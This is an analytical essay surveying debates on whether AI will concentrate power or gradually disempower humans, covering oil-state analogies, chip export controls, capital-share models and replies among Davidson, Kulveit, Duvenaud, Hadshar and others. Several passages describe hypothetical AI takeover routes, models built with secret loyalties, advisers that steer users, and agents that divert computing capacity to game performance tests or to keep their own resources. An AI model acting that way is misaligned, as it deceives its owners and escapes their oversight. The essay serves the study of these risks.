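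*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) offers a way to reconcile these findings. It found that oil began to hinder transitions to democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and kept much more of the revenue. If this is right, oil hinders these transitions only when the government gets the money.

At the moment companies collect most of the income from AI, and governments still get most of their revenue from taxing people. The comparison with oil would become much closer if AI companies paid most of a state's taxes. Irwin and colleagues want governments to tax AI early, before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. A large tax would pay for public services, but it could also weaken that incentive by giving the government an income that doesn't depend on citizens' work.

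Norway is the usual counterexample. It was a stable democracy with a capable civil service long before companies found oil there in 1969, and it still is one. Oil seems to help dictators stay in power more than it helps anyone overthrow a democracy, which is somewhat reassuring for countries that are already democracies when AI revenue arrives. The richer Gulf monarchies show another possible result. Most of their citizens live well but have little say in government, so their disempowerment is relative rather than absolute.

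In some ways AI could be worse than oil. An oil state still needs people to teach, nurse, build and fight, even if many of them come from abroad, but sufficiently advanced AI and robots could do all of this work. Norway developed its institutions when the state needed its people, so its example may not show that such institutions would survive in a state that no longer did.

In other ways AI gives rulers less than oil does, because an oil field can't move to a country with lower taxes. Trammell and Patel expect capital to become even more mobile after full automation, because robot factories won't need skilled workers nearby. Equipment would also wear out or go out of date quickly, so owners could move by building the next factory elsewhere. A government might then have to please AI companies to keep its revenue, which wouldn't necessarily make it more attentive to citizens.

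Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive even if labour became nearly useless. As long as it lasts, they argue, redistribution should get easier, since governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work. They also suggest that people can gain power from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them, and that AI may give many people destructive abilities. Fear of those abilities seems a poor foundation for democracy, because a government that feared its citizens might make concessions but could also watch them more closely, and AI would make surveillance cheaper.

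### What governments can block

Governments can gain power from AI before they collect any revenue from it. They can already decide who may buy chips, sell models or publish research, and AI makes each of these decisions more valuable.

In November 2026, the United States used its position in the chip industry to gain influence abroad. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, which gave them computing power without importing the chips. A rule in force since November 19 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. This gives American officials influence over deals between Chinese customers and data centres in third countries. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the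 gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to chips abroad entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

On October 16, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website or app, and it exempts technology that is already public, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, however, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese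 AI* (2026). Chinese officials can therefore already see which companies are exporting which of these technologies.

Within their own borders, governments have more direct ways to pressure AI companies. Jennings obtained OpenAI's safety commitments because the company was restructuring under Delaware law. The Federal Trade Commission has sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. According to POGO, government contracts and regulatory approvals can also affect how well a company does.

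A dispute over cryptography shows how far this pressure goes when no law backs it. Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in cryptography and told the government about them. The National Security Agency then asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times story summarised in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026). The companies replied on December 5 in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

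The agency made a request, and the companies partly addressed its concern on their own terms. Both gained an advantage over everyone else, because the companies know about weaknesses that the public can't examine and the government learned of them before other states. People who rely on encryption have to trust that the companies and the agency will handle this knowledge well.

### Citizens with less leverage and countries without chips

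Citizens lose out when their government can safely ignore them, even if they keep the vote. Britain's early industrial period gives some idea of how workers can fare when they have little bargaining power. Irwin and colleagues point out that between about 1790 and 1830 output per worker grew rapidly while real wages stagnated. Power looms replaced hand weavers, who couldn't bargain for a share of the gains. Most British workers also couldn't vote at the time. Citizens of today's democracies are better placed, because they can vote for redistribution while their work still gives them some economic leverage.

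Voters outside the countries that lead in AI have a harder time regulating its main developers. Irwin and colleagues describe a "Compute North" of rich countries that have most of the advanced chips and legal authority over them, and a "Compute South" that has to rent computing power. A country that rents can lose access when another government changes its rules. It may also collect little tax from the companies that serve it, because multinationals can shift ownership of software and other digital assets to subsidiaries in low-tax countries.

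Poor countries may also lose their main way of becoming rich. Trammell and Patel write that for about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Rich countries mostly have to invent better technology to grow, while poor countries can import existing machines and methods for their underused workers to use. Factories have moved to places with low wages because a sewing machine adds a lot to output where many people would otherwise have little work.

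Full automation would remove that advantage, since a robot factory gains nothing from cheap workers nearby. Suppose one country has $200,000 of capital per person, another has $20,000, and every dollar of capital now produces the same amount in both. If both reinvest the same share of their income, the first will still be ten times richer per person a century later. Trammell and Patel conclude that countries' incomes would stay roughly proportional to the capital they started with. The poorer country could still grow quickly, and cheap AI doctors and teachers might improve life there a great deal, but it would not catch up.

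Natural resources could help some countries. American companies are building data centres in the Gulf because of its oil, not its workers. But Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources receive about 5% of world income, so even a country with valuable minerals may not gain much. Foreigners also own many of the developing world's resources, including about half of South Africa's.

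A robot factory in a poor country might do even less for the people around it, because it would employ few locals and send its profits to owners abroad. The country that attracts the most capital, meanwhile, might soon outgrow the rest of the world combined. Trammell and Patel warn that it could then threaten any countries that tried to sanction it.

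## The view that the early winners keep their power

A country that outgrew the rest of the world combined would be an early winner that nobody could catch. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks gradual delegation is much more likely to leave a small group of people in charge than to leave nobody in charge. His argument depends on the large assumption that the AI systems are aligned.

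### Davidson's argument

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his reply to Kulveit and colleagues, Davidson grants that people will stop earning wages. But he argues that the data centres, robots and companies will still have owners, who will be human by default. If AI systems receive no pay, all income goes to these owners. They won't need business talent, because an AI system can invest for them.

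Davidson thinks it would change little if companies started paying AI systems, since anyone with enough computers can copy a good one. Suppose a system costs $2 an hour to run and earns $10. Companies would add copies until the pay fell to little more than $2, leaving the systems almost nothing to save. If their pay somehow stayed high, governments could tax more than half of it and give the money to people.

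One reader objected that the same reasoning would prove that companies can never grow, since competition also pushes their revenue towards their costs. But some companies earn more than their costs for years and reinvest the difference. Davidson answered that AI wages wouldn't be exactly at the limit but would probably be close to it.

Officials would keep their power for a different reason. The leaders of the United States and China would have aligned AI advisers that answered their questions truthfully, so they would at least know if they were about to lose control, even if they could not agree on how to prevent it.

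On this view, the freight owners who sign plans they can't judge have a bad AI system. An aligned system would explain the plan, and if the owners wanted to serve remote villages at a loss, it would work out how. Davidson thinks that delegating to aligned AI could increase people's effective control, because the AI would be better at getting people what they want than they are themselves.

Much of this conclusion is already contained in the premise that the AI systems are aligned. If "aligned" means that a system does what its owner wants, then an owner who wants to stay in power has very capable help. Kulveit replied that a government's or company's systems would more likely be aligned with the institution than with the person who nominally runs it. Whether Davidson is right therefore depends partly on whose wishes the systems follow.

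Davidson does think everyone could lose power even if alignment is solved. He guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. If those had a 30% chance, for example, this would have about a 3% chance, which is still high for an outcome that might be permanent. The guess comes from rough notes that took a couple of days, and it isn't based on a calculation.

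Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, selling systems that don't seek power but divert over 99% of what they produce to their own purposes. People who refuse to use the systems fall behind, while users come to accept the waste. He found this story more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely. The story also relies on misaligned AI. When he assumed that alignment was solved, he had to suppose that companies would stop offering truthful AI because customers and governments preferred flattery.

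### How saving used to limit inequality

Davidson's argument is about owners as a group. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel ask which owners come out ahead. They build on the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in a 2013 book that inequality tends to keep growing until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, but that his argument will probably hold in the future.

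They explain the past with the example of a desert where a few people own all the oases. Suppose ten owners each sell 100 barrels of water a day at $10 a barrel, and one of them digs a second oasis. With 1,100 barrels for sale, the price drops to $9, and the digger earns $1,800 a day instead of $1,000. The other nine now earn $900 each, so they lose $900 a day in total, which is more than the $800 the digger gains.

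The others then dig too. Once the owners have doubled their water to 2,000 barrels, the price is down to $4 and each owner earns $800, less than at the start. Everyone else in the desert pays less for water. Capital has mostly worked the same way, because machines needed workers, as trucks need drivers. Saving alone didn't give the rich a growing share of income.

The effect of extra capital on the capital share depends on how easily companies can replace workers with machines, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. The economist Brian Albrecht gives an example in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment, and companies respond by using 20% more equipment for each worker, the elasticity is about 2. Extra capital raises the capital share if the elasticity is above 1 and lowers it if the elasticity is below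 1, as extra water lowered the oasis owners' income. Most estimates for the past are well below 1.

Full automation would push the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above 1. An owner could then add machines without reducing other owners' income much. Trammell and Patel think saving by the rich would then widen inequality, as Piketty said it always had.

### How small differences become large ones

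In an economy like this, nearly all income comes from capital, so a fortune's growth rate is roughly its rate of return times the share of that return its owner saves. If one person earns 25% a year and saves four-fifths of it, their fortune grows 20% a year, while the fortune of someone who earns 20% and saves three-quarters grows 15%. If both start with $1 million, the gap between them grows as follows.

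| Years | Fortune growing at 20% | Fortune growing at 15% | Ratio | Faster saver's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $6.2 million | $4.0 million | 1.5 | 60% |
| 25 | $95 million | $33 million | 2.9 | 74% |
| 50 | $9.1 billion | $1.1 billion | 8.4 | 89% |
| 100 | $83 trillion | $1.2 trillion | 70.5 | 99% |

After 50 years the ratio is (1.20 ÷ 1.15)⁵⁰, or about 8.4, and it keeps growing without limit. The slower saver's fortune has grown more than a thousandfold, but if influence depends on one's share of total wealth, the slower saver has lost most of that influence.

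The gap would stop growing only if everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved the same share and earned the same return. Even then, Trammell and Patel expect inequality to settle at a very high level. They measure it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it. The coefficient is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, and the highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. They suggest that full automation might raise the coefficient to about 0.95.

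Large investors will probably earn higher returns than small ones. Piketty found that between 1980 and 2010 the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones, apparently because they could afford better managers and had access to more investments. AI advisers might narrow this difference, but a bigger budget would still buy better advice, and small savers would still be unable to invest in many private companies.

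Scott Alexander, in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, considers the milder case in which everyone has equally good AI advisers and so earns the same return. An essay on the blog No Set Gauge had argued that this would permanently freeze the ranking of rich and poor. Alexander gives eight reasons to doubt it. One, which he finds "pretty likely", is that governments will stay in control and voters will tax the idle rich. He adds that ordinary people who start investing early could end up far ahead of those who start later. If money grew a thousandfold in a year, someone who invested half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million a year later, while a neighbour who had spent it all would still depend on the next payment.

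In the past, an entrepreneur with a good idea could also overtake an heir, but Trammell and Patel expect AI systems to do the entrepreneur's work and the profits to go to whoever owns the systems. Heirs could still squander their fortunes, and their families would then find it nearly impossible to recover. Trusts that stop heirs from spending the capital would therefore gain a growing share of the world's wealth.

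Even in this model, most early winners don't keep their place. Those who keep it start out richest, save almost everything, bind their heirs to do the same and take the right amount of risk. Trammell and Patel define the right amount with the Kelly rule, a formula for how much to stake so that wealth grows fastest in the long run. For a bet at even odds that wins 60% of the time, the right stake is a fifth of one's money. An investor who stakes everything each time will sooner or later lose it all, while staking 1% will hardly increase their wealth. A freight owner who lives well on the dividends might be rich for life and still leave heirs with very little power.

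### What the model assumes

Trammell and Patel assume that nobody taxes capital heavily enough to stop the spiral, that property rights survive, and that people own the AI systems. In their account, future AI entrepreneurs are capital that a family can own and pass on. Kulveit disputes this in a comment on their essay. He expects AI systems to end up owning the capital and the human share to fall to about zero.

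The arithmetic is the same for any kind of owner. If an organisation run by AI systems could keep its own profits and reinvest all of them, its fortune might grow at 20% while the richest human family's grew at 15%. The model therefore can't show that humans will stay on top, because it assumes that the fastest-growing fortunes are theirs.

Albrecht disputes a different assumption. He finds it plausible that AI will raise the capital share, but thinks Trammell and Patel conclude too quickly that it will approach 100%. He argues that unless machines are perfect substitutes for people in every kind of work, the share could get that high only if capital kept growing without limit, and people will keep saving enough for that only if the return stays high enough. An investor who wants 5% a year from equipment that loses 10% of its value each year needs a gross return of 15%. Trammell and Patel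 cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value a year, which would raise the required return to 35%. Faster progress makes machines better at replacing people, but it also raises the return investors need, because existing machines become obsolete sooner.

If returns eventually fell below that level, investment would slow until it only replaced what wore out, and the capital share of income might settle at 60% or 70%. Workers would still have some income and probably some bargaining power. Most people would be much better off than in the outcome Trammell and Patel describe, but wealth could still become concentrated, because the more patient owners could buy out the rest.

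### Hadshar's three routes to concentrated power

People could own most of the world's wealth without ruling the world. Rose Hadshar, also at Forethought, wrote *Extreme power concentration* for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. The article describes three ways a few people could come to make all the important decisions, which she expects to work mostly in combination.

The first is a deliberate power grab. Large projects have always needed many willing people. The Manhattan Project, for example, employed 130,000 at its peak. Someone planning a coup has to persuade soldiers and officials to join in or at least stand aside. With enough AI workers, a small group wouldn't have to persuade anyone. A head of state could have military systems trained to obey him rather than the law. A company could build a secret loyalty into its models, which would pass it on to the models they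 help train, and some of those could eventually run parts of the army. A country with much better AI could hack other countries' military systems.

The second route is economic. Governments may come to need their citizens less, as oil states do, and one company or country may grow so rich that others can't enforce decisions against it. Hadshar told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi that AI will also make money more useful for gaining power. A billionaire who wants a million employees today has to find them, train them and get them to work together, and some will refuse to do certain things. AI workers can be copied as fast as their owner can buy computers.

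In the third route, which Hadshar calls epistemic interference, the public loses its ability to see what is happening. Companies and governments may hide what their best systems can do, or events may move too fast for people to follow. People would then rely on AI advisers, whose advice might favour the companies that built them even if nobody intended this. Powerful groups could also use AI to tailor a persuasion campaign to each member of a legislature.

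Hadshar's article shows how the routes could combine in a fictional company called Apex AI. Apex gets three of the nine seats on a council that oversees all American AI development, and it supplies the council's AI advisers. The president wants to block Apex's merger with a rival, but the council's economic models predict collapse if he does. Citizens ask their own AI advisers, most of which come from Apex or the rival, and the advisers say the merger is good for the country. The proposal to block the merger fails, and a few years later the executives shape every major decision without having staged a coup.

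Elections could continue while the early winners hold power. In an 80,000 Hours interview published in March 2026, Hadshar imagined American parties choosing their candidates with the help of biased AI systems from big technology companies. The candidates would compete over who offered the best state payments, and voters would be content because they were getting richer. A small group would decide foreign policy and investment. Most people would be disempowered only relative to this group, though Hadshar also worries about mass starvation, since rich countries already let people in poor ones die when it would cost little to help them.

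Such a regime might last longer than earlier dictatorships. Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies, and the Soviet Union had to compete with countries that were visibly richer. A group that ruled the whole world would have no foreign rivals, and if machines did all the work, its subjects couldn't threaten to strike.

Hadshar acknowledges obstacles to extreme concentration of power. Nearly everyone would lose from it, including most people who are powerful now, which gives many of them reason to resist it. Rival AI companies may also stay too close together for any one of them to dominate. In *New 80k problem profile*, a post about her article, she writes that she found surprisingly little analysis of how epistemic interference would work in practice. This gap is serious because the other two routes are much easier to block if people can anticipate them.

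### When does disempowerment go beyond concentration?

Other readers of Kulveit and colleagues' paper shared Davidson's doubts. According to a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger are among those who think gradual disempowerment is a real problem but not an existential threat on its own.

Roger asked at what point the effects described in the paper would add up to more than power concentration. Shareholders today know very little about what their companies do, but they still receive the profits and can spend them as they like. He would expect much the same if AI ran the companies, so something else would have to go wrong for shareholders to lose their purchasing power. He wanted a simple story in which every step was plausible and power ended up with AI systems instead of shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians.

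Greenblatt argued that ordinary selfishness might be enough to prevent that ending. Board members and shareholders want to keep their power, and they can ask an AI system whether a proposed arrangement would take it away. If it would, they can vote against the arrangement without cooperating with anyone outside the company. The argument holds only if the system answers honestly and the company can afford to refuse. The freight owners, who lost two large contracts when they refused to sign, might have fully understood their position and still signed the next plan.

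These critics put the burden of proof on Kulveit and colleagues, which seems fair, since people with money and high office usually try to keep both. But nobody has seen the kind of economy in question, so the lack of a convincing account of how the early winners would lose power is only moderate evidence that they would keep it.

### What we should see if this view is right

For some years, the evidence may not show whether the early winners will keep their power or lose it. The labour share would fall and wealth would concentrate in either case, so America's record-low labour share can't show which will happen. Figures on how many people use AI won't show it either, because, as *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out, people who have AI write all their code haven't necessarily lost any power.

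The two outcomes should look different once AI systems run whole companies. If Davidson is right, the profits will still go to people who can spend them as they choose, and owners will be able to change a company's goals and have the change carried out, even when it costs money. It would count against his view if a growing stock of assets paid nothing to any human and could not be sold by one, or if boards kept replacing chief executives and their companies carried on exactly as before.

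Trammell and Patel's model also predicts that after full automation, newcomers will become rare among the largest fortunes and families that save more will pull steadily ahead. The model allows for new fortunes before then, so the many people now getting rich from AI companies are not evidence against it. Hadshar's economic route would be visible in the winners' share of the world's income. When her article came out in 2025, no country had more than a quarter of that income and no company had even 1%.

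A more direct test would be to look at who can settle a decision. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, propose tracking the smallest groups whose agreement is enough, and who belongs to them. On a board of seven that decides by majority, any four members are such a group. If two people can later decide by themselves, power has become more concentrated. If nothing passes without an AI system's approval, humans have started to lose power. The most extreme case in their model is a single group that decides everything, and on the view in this section, its members would be human.

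Counting votes could still mislead, because Moon and Boudreaux also warn that AI systems may control which options reach the people who vote. If three directors chose between two plans that an AI system had selected, power would appear to be concentrated in those three people. To find out whether it was, an investigator would have to see what happened when the directors proposed their own plan.

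## The view that the early winners lose their power in turn

Directors who propose their own plan may find that their company can't afford to carry it out. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to put more and more people in this position, in governments as well as companies, until nobody can change course. Their argument is much stronger for ordinary people, with whom it begins, than for directors.

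### Why economies and states serve people

The argument, which Mowshowitz goes through step by step in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures give people a fair amount of what they want. Kulveit and colleagues attribute this both to people's votes and purchases and to these systems' need for human work and thought. A government that let its people starve would soon run out of soldiers and taxpayers, even if it had abolished elections. This second protection is easy to overlook because every large society has had it.

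David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, thinks governments' need for their people explains most of the good treatment that people in the West have had from them for two or three centuries. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he told 80,000 Hours in 2025. One of his examples, taken from the political scientist Allan Dafoe, is Prussia, which began to educate its people in the 1700s. Armies with muskets were beating knights and poorly armed peasants, and they needed educated soldiers. The Prussian elite didn't want a more capable population but needed one for its army. Duvenaud suggests that competition could push states the other way once they no longer need people.

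Votes and purchases would then lose much of their force too. If human customers account for $70 of every $100 that companies take in, a company that ignores them will probably fail. But if companies run by AI do most of their business with each other, and human customers account for only $5, a company can ignore them and lose little revenue. Voters would also find it harder to back up their demands. Duvenaud recalls the Canadian truckers who drove to the capital and honked for weeks to protest against a vaccine rule, and in the future he describes, nobody would have a big truck to do this with.

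People without jobs would also have more time to protest, and more reason to if they could only raise their income by persuading the government to pay them more. Duvenaud thinks a state where 30% or 40% of people had time to protest would have to restrict protest to avoid collapse, whichever party was in power. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, wasn't sure that rivalry between countries would be fierce enough to leave leaders no choice, and the two didn't resolve the question in the interview.

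AI may also make existing bad incentives stronger. A video maker who switches from clickbait to educational films loses viewers to those who don't. Duvenaud argues that giving every video maker an aligned AI system wouldn't solve this, because each system would help its owner win viewers.

### How one loss could lead to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can't simply use one system to repair another. Voters might try to protect jobs by law, for example, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on changing the law and public opinion. If they succeed, they replace more workers and have more to spend.

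Culture may change as well. In the past, a group whose customs harmed its members tended to shrink or lose to its neighbours. Duvenaud gives the extreme example of the Cathars, a Christian sect that he says rejected both violence and sex, and that no longer exists. If machines did all the work and fighting, a country could adopt customs that were terrible for its people without becoming poorer or weaker. Davidson, who rejects much of the paper, calls this a great point.

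He also asks why the links between these systems couldn't work in people's favour. People start out with money, votes and a culture that mostly suits them, so they could use each to protect the others. One of the paper's co-authors replied that money and culture are closely tied, but that both could go wrong together. Davidson's question seems a good one, because the links explain how a loss could spread, but something else has to cause the first loss. For workers, the cause is falling wages. It's less clear what the cause would be for people who never depended on wages.

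### From skilled workers to heads of state

The argument implies that people lose power in a rough order, depending on when others can do without them. A senior freight planner who runs twice as many routes with AI stays a winner as long as the planner and the system together do better than the system alone. Once the delays caused by the planner's checks outweigh the mistakes they prevent, the company has no reason to keep paying for them. Duvenaud expects people to see human involvement in important work as irresponsible, like letting a child help a surgeon operate.

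Managers would be next. A manager who takes a day to approve a plan that a system made in seconds is the slowest part of the company. Mowshowitz expects people who oversee AI decisions to know that they can't make better ones and that they will probably be replaced if they argue.

Shareholders are harder to replace because they don't do any work. They would lose power if profits accumulated with AI systems or AI-run organisations instead of reaching them, or if money stopped buying influence.

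Officials could lose their power while doing their jobs better. Duvenaud expects politicians to pass on more and more of what AI advisers tell them, and thinks voters will feel better represented at first. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) presents a formal model of how such an adviser gains control. A system that can only talk comes to determine what happens as its user stops questioning its advice, and its answers influence how soon the user stops. A test before launch might show that no single answer can do much harm, but a minister who has had two years of good advice may no longer check any of it.

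Heads of AI companies and powerful states would go last. They can still order changes, and competitors can't easily take their place.

Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect the early part of this sequence. Wages give workers leverage, AI lowers wages, and there is some historical evidence of how states treat people they don't need. Their case about managers is also reasonable, since competition between companies is easy to observe. For shareholders and heads of state, they mostly assert that the same pressure applies and that anyone who resists it will lose to someone who doesn't. Even if they are right that a leader who refuses to delegate will lose power, one who delegates to a system that carries out his wishes might keep it.

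Duvenaud seems less concerned about this gap than the paper's critics. He thinks humans will eventually cede political control entirely, but doesn't consider this the main point. A human dictator who didn't need citizens would frighten him just as much. He thinks the most likely course is a gradual loss of influence followed by something quicker, such as a coup. If humans led the coup and kept control afterwards, the result would be power concentration.

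### Can a leader delegate and stay in charge?

Mowshowitz tries to fill the gap with an assumption he thinks the paper needed to state: people will increasingly set up AI systems to act without their owners' direct control, because systems that wait for instructions are slower. He imagines that everyone has a superhuman AI system that obeys only its user. A person with a goal will do best by giving the system that goal and leaving it alone, and someone who insists on staying involved will lose to someone who doesn't. For this to happen, no system has to disobey its user or work with the others against humans.

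In the freight story, an owner might tell the system to make as much money as possible and then stop reading its plans. Davidson points out that this owner can stay competitive and still collect the money. Competition gives the owner a reason to stop supervising the system, but not to let it keep what it earns.

Both could be right for a while. The owner has the money but may not be able to change the system's goal without falling behind. If the owner only ever wanted money, it's hard to see what has gone wrong. But if the owner later wants to serve remote villages at a loss, Mowshowitz would expect a rival to take over the business. The owner could still pay for the service out of past profits, but would have less to spend each year.

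One of the paper's co-authors, commenting on Davidson's notes, suggested that some leaders will give up their power knowingly. Such a leader might think "I'll be rich and powerful for the next hundred years", and accept that an AI system will then take over and do as it pleases. Each leader who does this makes it harder for others to refuse. A more cautious rival whose wealth grows a little more slowly will fall further behind every year, as families that save less do in Trammell and Patel's model, and may lose all influence long before an AI system takes over from the less cautious leader.

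Davidson objected that this story relies on misaligned AI, since the leader could otherwise hand power to a system that represented his interests. The co-author denied this and said leaders would be trading their distant future for present advantage, as people often do. But a leader has no reason to make that trade if a loyal system performs just as well. The co-author's further argument, that safe systems may perform much worse than unsafe ones, therefore matters more. If it is right, competition could stop people from using a solution to alignment even after they have found one.

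### Duvenaud on why ownership may not be enough

In his 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud compares today's owners to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see the new industries growing, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. As he understands it, they ended up slightly poorer in a much richer country. He sees a similarity with ordinary savers, who couldn't buy shares in Anthropic or xAI at the time, although nobody had planned to exclude them.

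These two examples suggest that early winners may lose power to other people, but they don't show that everyone will be disempowered. The aristocrats lost power to industrialists, who were also human. And as one reader of Davidson's notes pointed out, rules that keep small savers out of AI companies would keep AI systems out at least as firmly.

Duvenaud's case therefore depends on AI systems eventually holding wealth. He and Wiblin think it would be unstable to deny legal standing forever to the most productive and persuasive members of a society. Some AI systems would ask for rights, and some people would support them. Once they could own property, AI systems could earn higher returns than humans and slowly increase their share of wealth.

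Humans might still live very well for a long time, until the AI economy grew so large that land or energy became scarce again. Property taxes alone could then force people off their land. A family that pays 1% a year on an acre worth $100,000 owes $1,000, but it would owe $1 million if competition from AI companies raised the acre's value to $100 million. Duvenaud notes that some people already defend property taxes because they encourage older owners to leave houses that are bigger than they need.

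Wiblin found it odd that AI systems would bother with the last bit of Earth when they had the rest of the solar system, and he expected people to have secured an agreement by then. Duvenaud asked who could sign it, and compared the situation to a growing city next to a forest where monkeys live. A single government could set the forest aside for the monkeys, but without one, each new resident has a reason to clear a little more of it. He admitted, though, that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why humans couldn't keep collecting a small share of the income forever.

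### Davidson's version of the argument

The most detailed account of how everyone could lose comes from a critic, Davidson. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes rival AI companies across America, China, Europe and the Middle East, and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt the companies' models for particular customers. The AI systems don't seek power, but they waste most of what they produce. They do good work wherever someone can check it, and use the rest of their capacity for things of no value to humans.

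Suppose a company's AI systems produce $1 million worth of output, of which the owners receive $10,000, or 1%. If the company could produce only $2,000 without AI, the owners are five times better off using it. Every company therefore has a reason to use AI, even though 99% of the output is wasted from a human point of view. Owners who use AI gain on anyone who doesn't, while humans as a whole control a shrinking share of the economy.

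Davidson expects people's beliefs to shift to fit their interests. Users come to think that an AI system is entitled to some of what it makes, and they prefer systems that play down the risks. Developers stop studying how much their customers are losing, because the results would embarrass the developers. A minority still wants truthful AI and invests sensibly, but it has to use the same wasteful systems to keep up. Hundreds of executives and officials could in principle change direction, but staying on course won't kill them, so their selfish reasons to act are fairly weak.

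Davidson leaves out an earlier stage in which a small elite defeats everyone else, because he thinks such an elite would be very hard to dislodge. So in the most convincing account of universal disempowerment, power stays spread among many competitors, who lose it together rather than group by group. If Davidson is right, concentrating power early would make it less likely that all humans lose it, though people outside the elite would still lose theirs.

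Davidson doubts the story partly because companies could set millions of AI researchers to work on alignment as it unfolded. If these systems were decent to begin with, they would probably improve each other, and if they were bad enough to sabotage the research, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. The story therefore requires alignment to stay mediocre for years. Davidson suggests that alignment might keep getting harder as AI systems do more complicated work, but he doesn't claim that it will.

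### When trade stops protecting people

Two economic models from November 2026 test parts of this view. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) treats humans and AI as two parties bargaining over a fixed stock of resources and asks when humans end up at least as well off as they were before AI.

AI makes resources more productive, so humans need fewer of them to live as well as before. Suppose they need 20% of them. An AI system that cares nothing for humans will give up that much only if it would lose at least as much without their help. Both sides can therefore gain from trade while the system depends on people for more than a fifth of its output. People may still do badly, because a system that bargains well will pay them only enough to keep them working.

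Once the system can do everything itself, people can protect themselves only by threatening to do damage, and they must be able to destroy more than 20% of what it could produce. If they can destroy 10 units and the system makes 20, they can destroy half, and the threat is serious. If it makes 1,000, they can destroy only 1%, and the system will do better by refusing their terms.

After that, people depend on how much the system cares about them. Mohseni shows that the weight it gives to human welfare, on a scale from 0 to 1, must be at least

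κx ÷ (κx + 0.63)

where κ is what the system could achieve with all the resources and x is the share people need. With x at 20%, the minimum is 0.76 when κ is 10, but 0.97 when κ is 100 and 0.997 when κ is 1,000. The exact figures depend on the units. The minimum rises because each resource left to humans costs a more capable system more. If x falls as fast as κ grows, the minimum stays where it was, so Mohseni's claim that alignment must become nearly perfect holds only if AI systems' appetite for resources outgrows any saving in what people need.

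Competition among AI systems makes this harder. Suppose caring systems leave people 20% of their resources, selfish ones leave nothing, and systems that keep more resources spread faster. If monitors catch half of the selfish systems and take 30% of the resources of each one they catch, selfish systems lose 15% on average. They still keep 85% of their resources, compared with 80% for caring systems, so they spread faster and take over.

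The model also partly supports the proposed order in which groups would lose power. If several groups can supply something that AI systems need, they undercut each other and none of them gains. A group that is the only supplier keeps its advantage until AI hardly needs humans at all. For example, the only maker of a vital chip would keep its power longer than freight planners would.

But Mohseni assumes that AI systems act as though they had goals of their own, and that they become independent of humans as they improve. If AI remains a tool, the other party in the bargain is whoever controls it, and power becomes concentrated in their hands. The model also measures mainly how well off people are, but people could be richer than they were before AI and still have no say in where society is going.

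### Would markets limit the waste?

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) studies a case closer to Davidson's story. Companies give computing capacity to AI agents, which divide it between useful work and a task their owners never authorised. For example, a freight system might use capacity to score well on performance tests instead of finding better routes. The agent values both its score and the company's profit, and the owner can't control how it divides the capacity.

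In Pinter's model, prices limit the waste. As agents divert more capacity, the supply of useful AI work for employees shrinks, so companies want fewer employees and wages fall. Each remaining hour of useful AI work then earns more profit, which gives agents a reason to do more of it.

Shared risks weaken this effect. Pinter assumes that diversion raises the chance of a loss that affects all companies. If there is a 20% chance of a disaster that destroys half of all income, an agent expects the company to keep only 90% of its profit on average. A test score keeps its full value to the agent, so cheating becomes relatively more attractive and the risk rises again. Because of this feedback, the economy can end up with either a little diversion or a lot.

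Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values and found that those values imply little diversion for now. These guesses are weak evidence about the real economy, but the model does show that competition needn't lead to the 99% waste Davidson imagined, at least while agents still care about profit. Agents in the basic version never save what they divert, so that version can't show whether they would grow rich at their owners' expense.

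### What this view predicts

If competition forces leaders to give up control, companies whose owners insist on approving important decisions should lose business to companies whose owners don't, and they should lose more as AI improves. If closely supervised companies are still doing well years after others have stopped checking, the pressure is weaker than Mowshowitz thinks.

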